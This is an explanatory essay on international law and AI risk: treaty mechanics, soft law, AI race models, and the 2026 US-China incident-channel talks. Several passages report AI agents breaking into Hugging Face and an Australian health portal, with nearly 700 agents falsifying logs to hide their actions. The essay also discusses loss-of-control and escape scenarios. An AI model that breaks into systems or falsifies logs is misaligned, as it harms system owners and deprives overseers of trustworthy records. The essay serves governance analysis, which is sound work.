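# International organisations and the prospects for binding international law on AI risks

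## The difference between voluntary and binding international commitments

International governance of AI risks is the effort by governments to agree on duties and limits for building and using artificial intelligence. They negotiate in talks between two countries, at the United Nations, at summits and through new organisations. Almost everything they have agreed so far is voluntary, so a state that ignores a summit declaration may annoy its partners but breaks no law. Some governments and researchers want binding rules, while others think such rules would be unworkable or harmful, and the debate uses legal terms much older than AI.

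The risks at issue cross borders. One is misuse, as when a criminal group in one country uses a model built in a second to break into hospital computers in a third. Another is loss of control. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, notes that some researchers expect developers might lose the ability to control the most advanced systems, and that the harm could be severe once such systems are part of energy or financial networks. If a system that helped run a shared power grid stopped responding to its operators' commands, every country on the grid would be affected. Military use is also a concern. Baker gives the example of a malfunction in an AI system within nuclear command and control, which could cause a catastrophe without anyone intending harm.

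### Where legal obligations come from

To identify international law, lawyers usually start with Article 38 of the *Statute of the International Court of Justice* (1945), the founding text of the UN's main court. Under Article 38, the Court decides disputes between states by applying treaties, international custom and general principles of law, and uses court judgments and the work of leading scholars to help determine the rules. Of these, treaties and custom matter most for AI.

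Article 2 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title, so a convention, charter, pact or protocol can be a treaty. The Convention does not cover treaties between states and international organisations, but it leaves their legal force intact. Many of its rules apply even to states that never joined it because, as LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* explains, it largely wrote down existing customary law.

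When a text's title does not settle whether it is binding, the accepted test is what the states intended. The Institut de Droit International (1983), an association of international lawyers, advised looking at the wording, the circumstances in which states adopted the text and how they behaved afterwards. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for clarifying international law, is now working on the same problem. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the conclusions of the Commission's drafting committee. Intention decides, case by case, and a sentence declaring the text non-binding is "normally sufficient" to prove that the states did not intend to be bound, though another clause, such as one on settling disputes, may point the other way. The Commission has adopted these conclusions only provisionally, and its list of further indicators of intention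 is due next year.

Texts that fail this test are soft law. They include declarations, guidelines, codes and pledges that states or companies announce without a legal duty to keep them. A single document can contain both binding and non-binding provisions. Santalova (2026), in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, describes two codes of conduct, raised in the Commission's debates, that are expressly non-binding except for one provision each, on mutual assistance in one and consultations in the other. Soft law can also have indirect legal effects. The Institut de Droit International accepted that even a bare declaration of intent may bind through estoppel, which stops a state from going back on a position after others have relied on it. Members of the Commission were cautious about extending estoppel to non-binding agreements, but several accepted that such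 agreements can help in interpreting a treaty or contribute to custom.

Customary international law consists of unwritten rules. Article 38 of the Court's statute describes custom as "a general practice accepted as law", which means that states must generally behave in a certain way and do so because they regard it as a legal duty, not from habit or convenience. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the standard example of a voluntary text becoming custom. The Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022) explains that states did not mean the Declaration to bind them in 1948 but that its provisions have since gained force as custom. No customary rule on training advanced AI seems to exist yet, because few states host that training and they have no settled practice that they treat as law. Baker points out, however, that human rights law and the law of armed conflict already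 constrain certain uses of AI.

UN Security Council decisions bind UN members, although Article 38 does not list them. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, which is a treaty, members agree to carry them out. The Council has used this power to make general rules. In *Resolution 1540* (2004), it ordered all states to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors such as terrorist groups. According to Chatham House, a British policy institute, the Council first found that the spread of these weapons threatened international peace, which allowed it to make binding rules under Chapter VII of the Charter. A similar resolution on AI would bind nearly every country at once, without each having to join. But any of the five permanent members, who include the United States and China, could veto it.

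### One agreement from negotiation to withdrawal

Treaties take longer, and at most stages of the process they bind fewer states than press coverage suggests. Suppose sixty states meet to negotiate a Frontier AI Notification Treaty, where frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The draft contains two duties that Baker lists among the options for a real regime. A party must notify the others before anyone on its territory starts training a model likely to pass a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, measured by an agreed test, at which extra duties begin. A party must also warn the others of any serious AI security incident.

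A draft treaty binds no state during negotiations, and governments can withdraw clauses they have proposed. Who represents a state still matters legally. Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can commit their state by virtue of their office, whereas a technology minister would ordinarily need a document of authorisation called full powers.

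The next step is adoption, which fixes the form and content of the text, according to the United Nations' *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions*. At an international conference, the default rule is that adoption requires a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting. Some forums work by consensus instead, so a single objection can block the text. If forty-five of sixty voting states are in favour, the two-thirds rule is met and the text is adopted, but none of those forty-five states has yet accepted the duty to notify.

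Thirty states then sign. A signature alone can bind a state if the treaty provides for that, but large treaties commonly require ratification too, as this one does. The signatories take on only an interim duty, under Article 18, not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A signatory would arguably breach that duty by passing a law that forbade its AI companies to tell the government about their training runs, but probably not by letting a company train a large model without notifying other states. A signatory can also end the duty by making clear that it will not join the treaty.

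Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts that the treaty binds it. Many constitutions require a vote in parliament first, but the act that counts internationally is the government's own, usually depositing a document with the treaty's official custodian. States that missed the signing can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of select depositary terms*. If State A ratifies within a month, before any other state, it still owes no notifications, because the treaty is not yet in force.

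The treaty's duties begin when it enters into force, which the negotiators set at the twentieth ratification. If they had not chosen a trigger, the default in Article 24 would have required every negotiating state to consent. Once in force, the treaty binds the twenty states that have ratified it, and they must perform it in good faith. The ten signatories that have not ratified owe only the interim duty. The thirty states that never signed have no obligations under the treaty, since it cannot bind them without their consent. If the country with the most advanced AI companies is among those thirty, most of the training runs that the negotiators had in mind fall outside the treaty.

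A treaty can take years to enter into force. States adopted the Vienna Convention in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980. The American Society of International Law's reprint, *Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), records 79 votes in favour. A gap of that length would cover many generations of AI models. To shorten the wait, negotiators can require fewer ratifications, or agree to apply some or all of the treaty provisionally before it enters into force, as Article 25 permits.

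States can also narrow what they accept. When State B ratifies, it attaches a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes part of the treaty's effect for that state, to exempt its military models. It may do this unless the treaty forbids such reservations or the exemption conflicts with the treaty's object and purpose. If State C raises no objection within twelve months, the law generally treats it as having accepted the reservation. The exemption is mutual, so State C need not notify State B about its own military models either, though it still owes that notice to the other eighteen parties. Even if State C objects, the exempted duties still do not apply between the two states, unless State C refuses to have the treaty in force with State B at all.

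Later changes to a treaty also require consent. Baker expects that a regime for advanced AI would have to update its thresholds from time to time. Under the default rule in Article 40, however, an amendment does not bind a party that declines it, so some members could be bound by the new threshold and others by the old one. Drafters can avoid this only by including a special amendment procedure in the original treaty.

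Withdrawal depends first on the treaty's own terms. Suppose this treaty allows a party to leave on six months' notice. If State A gives notice, it remains bound for those six months and is then free of future duties, while the treaty continues for the nineteen remaining parties. If the treaty had no exit clause, Article 56 would bar State A from withdrawing unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implied a right to withdraw. Even then, State A would have to give at least twelve months' notice.

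### How a treaty reaches companies

None of the states in this example trains the models the treaty covers. As Baker observes, corporate labs design almost all of the most powerful models, using privately made chips and commercial data centres. A treaty binds the states that join it and usually reaches companies through national law. State C ratifies the treaty, then passes a statute requiring any lab on its territory to report planned training runs to a ministry and fining those that do not. The ministry passes the reports on to the other parties. State C is accountable to those parties under the treaty, and it holds the lab accountable through its own regulators and courts.

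The arrangement can fail when a state does not turn the treaty into national law. If State C's parliament never passes the statute, State C has broken the treaty, but a lab that does not report has broken no rule. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a state from using its domestic law as an excuse, so a deadlocked parliament is no defence, but the other parties can complain only to the government. Even in the countries where a ratified treaty automatically becomes part of national law, a duty written for states rarely specifies what a company must file, with whom, or the penalty for not filing. A lab that moves its training to a data centre in a country outside the treaty may also escape the duty altogether, unless its home state regulates what its companies do abroad.

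States could write duties for companies directly into a treaty. Baker calls this possible but less common, and thinks states would probably still be mainly responsible for enforcing them. The International Court of Justice could not hear a case against a lab, because only states can be parties before it. Resolution 1540 also worked through states. The Security Council wanted to stop terrorists and traffickers, so it ordered governments to legislate.

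Company pledges are even further removed from international law. The Commission's definition of a non-binding international agreement covers states, their agencies and regions, and international organisations, and Fife reports that the drafting committee deliberately excluded private entities. When an AI company promises at a summit to test its models, only national law can give that promise legal force.

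### Whether a text binds and how much it demands

A text can be binding without being strict, or the reverse, although people often use "binding" to mean "strict". The clauses below are invented, but their wording is typical of such texts.

| | Leaves much to the signatory | Sets a precise duty |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | "Each party shall take appropriate measures to promote safe AI." | "Each party shall report every serious AI incident within 72 hours." |
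| Voluntary | "We will work together towards trustworthy AI." | "We will release no model above the threshold before 30 days of outside testing." |

A government could ratify the treaty clause at the top left and comply by pointing to a research grant it already funded, without changing anything it does. Following the pledge at the bottom right would delay a product by a month, so it would require a larger change from signatories, even though no court could enforce it under international law.

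A binding obligation can still leave states wide discretion. Resolution 1540 requires states to adopt "appropriate effective laws", but leaves each government considerable room to decide which laws those are. States must perform their obligations in good faith and read a treaty in the light of its purpose, so a government that did nothing would breach even a loosely worded one. But it is much easier to prove that a government missed a 72-hour deadline than that its laws were not "appropriate". Some treaties are deliberately general. A framework convention sets broad duties and a standing process, and leaves the detailed limits to later agreements, often protocols, which are further treaties attached to the first.

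The two properties also affect each other during negotiations. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a summary from a British research programme, argues that non-binding agreements on AI are quicker to adopt, easier to adapt and more attractive to join, because breaking them carries no built-in penalty. Its main example is UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which covers subjects from surveillance to the environment and applies to all of the organisation's members, more than 190 states. Governments and companies can also be more willing to make specific promises when breaking them has few consequences. A legal duty tends to make them more careful, and negotiators who need more ratifications may get them by weakening the wording or allowing reservations. A government that wants to look committed while keeping its freedom of action can therefore use a vague treaty about as well as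 a voluntary declaration.

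## The case for and against acting through international organisations

A government can regulate the AI companies on its own territory without a treaty, and that is enough to achieve much of what people want from AI law. Acting through an international organisation is worthwhile only if it achieves something that national law cannot.

### What states cannot get alone

International organisations can produce evidence that rivals will both believe. If an American institute reports that a Chinese model can help build a weapon, Beijing has reason to suspect the motive, and the same holds in reverse. Neither government can easily dismiss a finding that its own scientists signed. The UN now has a 40-member scientific panel on AI, although the United States voted against it. The panel has warned that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act (Stokel-Walker, 2026,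 *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

States also need common tests, because if two countries measure hacking ability with different sets of tasks, the same model could be above a capability threshold in one and below it in the other. In March 2025 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, adopted a standard for benchmarking general-purpose models, and its backers are now turning it into a testing system.

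Incident reports are useful mainly if everyone files them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over four days, according to the newsletter *A Look At The Facts*. A government that knew how this happened could check its own labs for the same fault. But no state gains much by publishing its failures while others hide theirs. In September 2026 Finland and Norway initiated a call for mutual reporting, among other measures. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission as its backers. According to cash.ch, a Swiss news site, the backers also want outside experts to test models before release. They ask UN members to consider a global body that would set binding standards, carry out checks and convene states when models pass certain capability limits. Neither the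 United States nor China had signed.

Some countries bear the risks of AI but build no frontier models. According to a joint statement by two civil society networks, covered in CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026), a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of AI data centre capacity. Kenya, which backed the Finnish-Norwegian call, cannot regulate a lab in California, but it would have some leverage in an organisation where each state has one vote, as the lawyer Jianyun Huang argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026).

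Huang also says that institutions provide "stable expectations of reciprocal compliance", meaning that each side can count on the other to hold back too. This is probably their most valuable function for the risks of frontier AI.

### Two states and a race

Suppose State A and State B each choose between restraint and racing. Restraint means developing AI no faster than safety work allows. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

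| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and B can reason in the same way. Both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A joint declaration in favour of restraint would not change the outcome, because each side would still gain by breaking it.

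If an unsafe race also harms the winner, for example because the winner loses control of its own system, the payoff for racing alone might fall from 4 to 2 while the other payoffs stay the same. Neither side would then want to leave mutual restraint, which is worth 3 to each. But if A expects B to race, racing is still better for A, by 1 to 0. A's choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to restrain. If A puts that probability at q, restraint is worth 3q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so restraint is better when q is above one half. An organisation that raised each side's confidence in the other's restraint from 40% to 60% could end the race without punishing anyone.

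If racing alone again has a payoff of 4, but an organisation detects racing with probability p and a detected racer loses L, racing alone is worth 4 − pL on average. This is less than the 3 from mutual restraint when pL exceeds 1, so the penalty must be greater than 2 if the chance of detection is 50%, and greater than 10 if it is 10%. If the penalty also applies when both sides race, racing against a racer is worth 1 − pL on average. When pL exceeds 1, this is less than the 0 from restraining, so a state would restrain even if the other raced. This assumes that somebody is left to impose the penalty once both have broken the agreement. If nobody is, mutual racing remains stable alongside mutual restraint.

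All these numbers are invented. They illustrate the reasoning and measure nothing.

### What published race models assume

Researchers who have built more careful versions disagree about which game the states are in, mostly because they treat the harm from a disaster differently.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, model two countries that choose a baseline or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for people at most tasks. The first to reach it gets A and the other gets B. A baseline country facing an accelerating rival gets there first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

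(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, each country expects 6 when both stay on the baseline. A country that accelerates alone expects 8 − c, so it gains by accelerating if c is below 2. If c is above 2, mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, whatever the value of c, because a country whose rival accelerates loses c either way and improves its chances of winning by accelerating too.

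The blog post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* makes the same point in terms of probability. If a disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance that building causes disaster exceeds 10%. If a disaster is only as bad as victory is good, the chance must exceed 50%. So people who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether mutual restraint is stable, because they value winning differently.

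Some models predict a race because they leave out the risk of disaster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, and assumes that safety work slows capability growth, so each state cuts safety to the minimum. This result follows almost automatically, because the formula counts no harm from lower safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that the case for racing has the form of a prisoner's dilemma but reject its payoffs. They argue that racers overestimate what they would gain by winning and, by racing, make their opponents more likely to race.

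Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, and losing control of such a system would threaten the state that built it. They conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to. They are optimistic about monitoring partly because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That claim has held up poorly, because the companies building the most capable models now sell them to the public.

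*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that may differ in capability and that each either pause or race towards superintelligence. It assumes a 15% chance that a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win, the paper's formulas make a mutual pause stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A state would pause even if its rival raced only if that ratio were above about 8.9. Between those figures, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. The 15% is loosely based on surveys of experts, and two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model also treats each state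 as a single rational actor that chooses once.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race over time between two firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses its speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leader gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits permanently. At low risk, only racing is stable. At high risk, permanent racing is not stable, because a leader gains by slowing down, even briefly, against a rival that never slows. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can last. In one worked example from this middle range, a leader facing a constant racer earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing first, so the race continues even though the difference is only 1.5%.

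*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same three ranges for a game in which disaster hits only the player who takes the risk. When players can choose only between always safe and always unsafe development, unsafe play is the sole equilibrium if the maximum risk is below about 52%, and safe play is the sole equilibrium if it is above about 92%. These thresholds are very high, as one would expect when unsafe play does no harm to the other player.

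The models also differ on whether openness helps, which matters for an organisation whose job is to share information. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, a firm that hides its progress can build a lead before its rival reacts, so restraint survives only if that delay is short. Outside evaluators inside the labs would help by shortening it. In an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, as Roussel and colleagues summarise it, knowing too much about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely because players cut back on safety. The two results are compatible because each team in the older model chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what others do, so learning that it is behind only gives it a reason to cut corners. Where players can respond to a breach, the same information helps to deter it. Publishing who is ahead before states have agreed on any restraint could therefore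 do harm.

These models take the danger of the race as an input rather than estimating it, and governments act on the danger they perceive. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries share one assessment, which is a strong assumption for Washington and Beijing. A scientific panel that both trusted could change their incentives just by bringing their estimates closer together. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that cumulative shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials may come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seems worse, and that a race would itself make joint safety research harder.

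### Objections and replies

**Slowness.** Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, told a summit in Geneva in July 2026 that agreement among 193 member states is "almost impossible". Stokel-Walker reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, considered binding global frameworks out of reach in the current political climate. Baker notes that the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took more than ten years from the first UN discussions, and AI will look very different in ten years. To address this, Huang proposes starting with a framework convention and adding protocols as states agree on them. States can also move faster than the IAEA's history suggests. China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and its founders signed an agreement a year later. But founding an organisation is easier than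 agreeing limits on frontier models, which would take longer, so the objection is only partly answered.

**The lowest common denominator.** In September 2026 all members of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes China and Russia, endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding American text that discourages new regulators for AI. *A Look At The Facts* points out that a text that asks every signatory to do less is easier to endorse than one that asks for more. A consensus rule weakens texts further, because they can demand only what the least willing state will accept. The founding treaty of the International Civil Aviation Organization takes a different approach. A state that departs from a standard must notify the organisation of the difference, so the standard can stay high and everyone can see who falls short. Völkerrechtsblog credits this rule with near-universal adoption.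 But the approach may suit aviation better than AI, because a country whose aircraft other states distrust loses routes, while a lab that hides a dangerous training run may gain by it.

**Capture by rival governments.** At the Geneva summit a Chinese state-backed academy was leading the work on model evaluation, and Chinese experts led a new group on AI in robots. Whoever writes a test has a large say in what counts as safe, so Western governments have grounds for concern. But staying away makes the problem worse. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs an ITU study group on security, complained at the summit that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while their Chinese counterparts have planned and organised. Companies can capture a body too. The UN's new AI for Good Global Commission includes executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE but has no seats for civil society or academics.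 Voting rules and an independent staff would reduce both dangers.

**Losing a technological lead.** The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a ban on superintelligence would give China an enormous advantage, and pointed to the Chinese technology company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion. This is a good argument against a one-sided pause, as the 0 in the payoff table shows. It is weaker against a pause that binds both sides, because the leader has the least to lose from one in Roussel and colleagues' model. With the other settings unchanged, a state with an 80% chance of winning accepts a mutual pause when the catastrophe is only 0.04 times as bad as a safe win is good. The state that is behind accepts only when the ratio reaches about 3.1, so it would be harder to persuade and more tempted to cheat. An American official could reasonably accept all this and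 still refuse to sign without a good way to detect cheating.

Binding rules on AI could become a barrier for poorer countries. Renata Dwan worked on the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. She told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that developing countries had asked whether "safety" was a way to block their access to a powerful technology. Some suspected a repeat of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a few states keep nuclear weapons that the rest must give up. The fear is reasonable, because a licence that a large American company can afford may shut out a laboratory in Nairobi. High thresholds would help, since they would exempt small models. Baker suggests a bargain in which leading states share the benefits of AI with countries that accept the limits. Another proposal, published on Völkerrechtsblog, is to create a fund for technology transfer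 and a shared pool of compute. Rich states would have to pay for these measures, and a promise to share later will not satisfy everyone. Dwan does see more agreement on safety now than during the Compact negotiations.

**Enforcing existing law would work sooner.** AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, raised this objection to the Finnish-Norwegian call in September 2026. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that governments are losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that the companies can carry on during the years a global agreement takes. According to cash.ch, he wants the EU and the American government to enforce European legislation and the laws against computer attacks, and to make developers liable. He said the prospect of prison terms for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the reckless behaviour.

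AlgorithmWatch is right about timing, since a prosecutor can open a case this month. But the law has gaps where the risk is greatest. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, finds that the EU's AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a product reaches the market, so an agent that escapes during a lab's own tests may fall outside it. Laws against hacking could still apply, but many require intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when an agent acts without instructions. Enforcement is also limited. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, describes criticism of its pace and resources, and the first on-site audits under the Act looked at software for screening job applicants and assessing credit. Even perfect enforcement in Europe and America would give neither any assurance about labs in China. Still, the proposal is compatible with a treaty and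 may be a condition for one, because a government that cannot enforce its current laws would struggle to enforce the new ones a treaty required.

### A universal body or a small group

Most of the objections are strongest against a body of 193 members. A small group of leading states could agree faster. Given the pace of AI development, Baker favours a minimal agreement between a few countries as quickly as possible.

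The coverage of an international agreement depends on which states join it. An agreement between the United States and China alone would reach the companies that control most of the world's AI data centres. One among the United States and its allies would leave out China, the rival whose behaviour worries them most. A universal body would in principle cover every place to which a lab might move, but the United States and China can stay outside it, or agree to join only after the other states have weakened the rules.

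Countries could also form a coalition without either power. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members to open their combined markets only to companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. The countries could also share testing facilities and monitor incidents together. An American company that wanted to sell in those markets would have to comply even if the United States never signed. This would give the coalition real leverage over products, but much less over models that a company uses only for its own research, which is also where the AI Act is weakest.

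A small group of states has less legitimacy, because the harms from a failure would not stop at its members' borders and people in poorer countries may be the least likely to see the benefits. Baker proposes starting small and opening the agreement to any state that accepts its rules. The precedent is a 1990 accord on chemical weapons in which the United States and the Soviet Union pledged to work towards a global ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993. For AI, this sequence would place early limits on the two states with the most to restrain. But states that joined later would be accepting rules they had no part in writing, unless the founders left the important ones open to renegotiation.

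## Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China are the smallest group of states that could do much about frontier AI. American and Chinese companies run most of the world's AI data centres, and each government fears losing the AI race to the other more than to anyone else. If the two governments agreed on a limit, they could press other states to accept it.

Some agreements between two governments are much harder to reach than others. A shared definition, such as that of a "serious AI incident", is among the easiest. A promise to warn the other side is harder, because somebody has to admit that something went wrong. Crisis contacts need officials on both sides who will answer at any hour and have the authority to act. Reciprocal limits, under which each side gives up something as long as the other does the same, are by far the hardest. Definitions, warnings and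 contacts are confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what either side may build. They do not change what each side stands to gain or lose from a race, and they work, if at all, by changing what each side expects the other to do.

### From Geneva to Washington

The United States and China held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. American officials raised China's misuse of the technology, Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on their industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round before Biden left office.

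In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. American policy already required this, so the United States gave up nothing, and neither side offered a way to verify compliance. The statement still has some value because both governments included it in their official accounts of the meeting, and each can cite it to the other.

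Donald Trump has met Xi three times in 2026. The first meeting, in Beijing in May, mainly prepared for the later ones. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on that trip, the presidents agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", and Xi was to visit Washington in the autumn. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists a White House memo on AI among the tensions around the meeting. The memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

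On 20 September, days before Xi's state visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held trade talks in New York that also covered AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, as Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports. That weekend, Bessent pressed for a direct line for AI incidents.

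Running the AI talks through the trade channel has advantages, since the officials already knew each other from trade consultations that had reached their eighth round, and Trump listens to Bessent on China. But it also makes the AI dialogue depend on the trade relationship. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI talks could easily collapse too.

### Two accounts of one agreement

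The state visit ended on 25 September with an agreement to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up the incident channel. The two governments issued separate announcements that match almost word for word, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both describe a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026".

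The two governments differ on what to call the technology. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the September visit, the two leaders agreed to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese announcement, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) summarises, kept "AI" throughout. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry, when asked about this, said that it "respects the US side's wording", which does not amount to adopting it.

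The difference could matter if officials had to read the channel's scope closely. Researchers use "superintelligence" in a much narrower sense, so a channel for "SI incidents" could seem to exclude an ordinary AI agent that breaks into a bank's systems. The Trump administration plainly uses the term for all AI, so the problem is small for now. But the two governments have not agreed on a name for the technology, and they are still far from agreeing on what counts as an incident.

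China also announced a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The governments made public only two press statements about the AI agreement, and neither contains a duty to report anything. The agreement looks like soft law under the test of intention that lawyers apply.

Neither government was offering to slow down AI development. Before the formal talks, Trump wrote about AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same view, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). Xi spoke publicly about keeping AI "always under human control", which is compatible with developing it as fast as possible. That same month, China's foreign ministry rejected calls from American AI companies for a slowdown and warned against spreading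 panic, according to iFeng's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026).

Trump went further after the summit. CBS News quotes him as saying that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American AI to China while America was ahead by "at least a year". In the race model by Roussel and colleagues, a large lead is a reason to accept a mutual pause, but Trump drew the opposite conclusion. His position is reasonable for someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely or expects China to cheat, and a confidence-building measure does little to change either belief about the long run.

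### What the incident channel still lacks

Suppose an agent built by an American lab gets into the network of a hospital in Chengdu and shuts down its records. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the channel to focus on roughly this kind of case, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The channel would help only if several steps happened in order, and the public statements leave most of them unspecified.

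A lab must first notice an incident and report it to its own government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The record so far is poor. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal in June 2026, the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to the publication Information Age. Even Australia, an American ally, waited three months, and a hospital in Chengdu facing a similar attack would need a warning sooner. Early reports may also be wrong. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the nearly 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs to hide what they were doing. A lab relying on such logs could give Washington a false account, which Washington would then pass to Beijing in good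 faith.

American officials next have to decide whether the event qualifies. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors as subjects of discussion, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the fund manager Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count too. Triolo suggests a simple trigger, an agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. That would cover the hospital incident but not an engineer in Shanghai copying a model onto a hard drive. A low threshold would produce many trivial notices, but officials would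 argue over whether a high one had been met while the hospital was still offline.

The two governments have not said who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo thinks it would need technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, points out that an incident touching nuclear command and control should reach both leaders quickly. Neither group can do the other's job. A security engineer can help isolate a rogue agent, while a president can assure another government that no attack is under way.

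Finally, Beijing has to believe the message. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, calls the channel a step in the right direction but says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that a break-in by AI agents was not deliberate. An apology alone is weak evidence, since a government that had attacked on purpose would send one too. A more convincing message would include information an attacker would want to keep secret, such as the accounts the agent was using and how to shut it out. But this is the information labs and intelligence agencies least want to share with a rival, because it shows how the agent got in. Triolo says whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

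Some of these gaps are normal two months after an announcement. In November, Bessent described a direct channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, which suggests that he wants notifications as well as a telephone number. Still, an agreement to set up a channel is much less than a working one, and neither side has announced a test message.

### Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set out what he wanted from the next summit (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Regular exchanges could lead to the common tests that a capability threshold needs. He also said nobody should have illusions about the differences between the countries.

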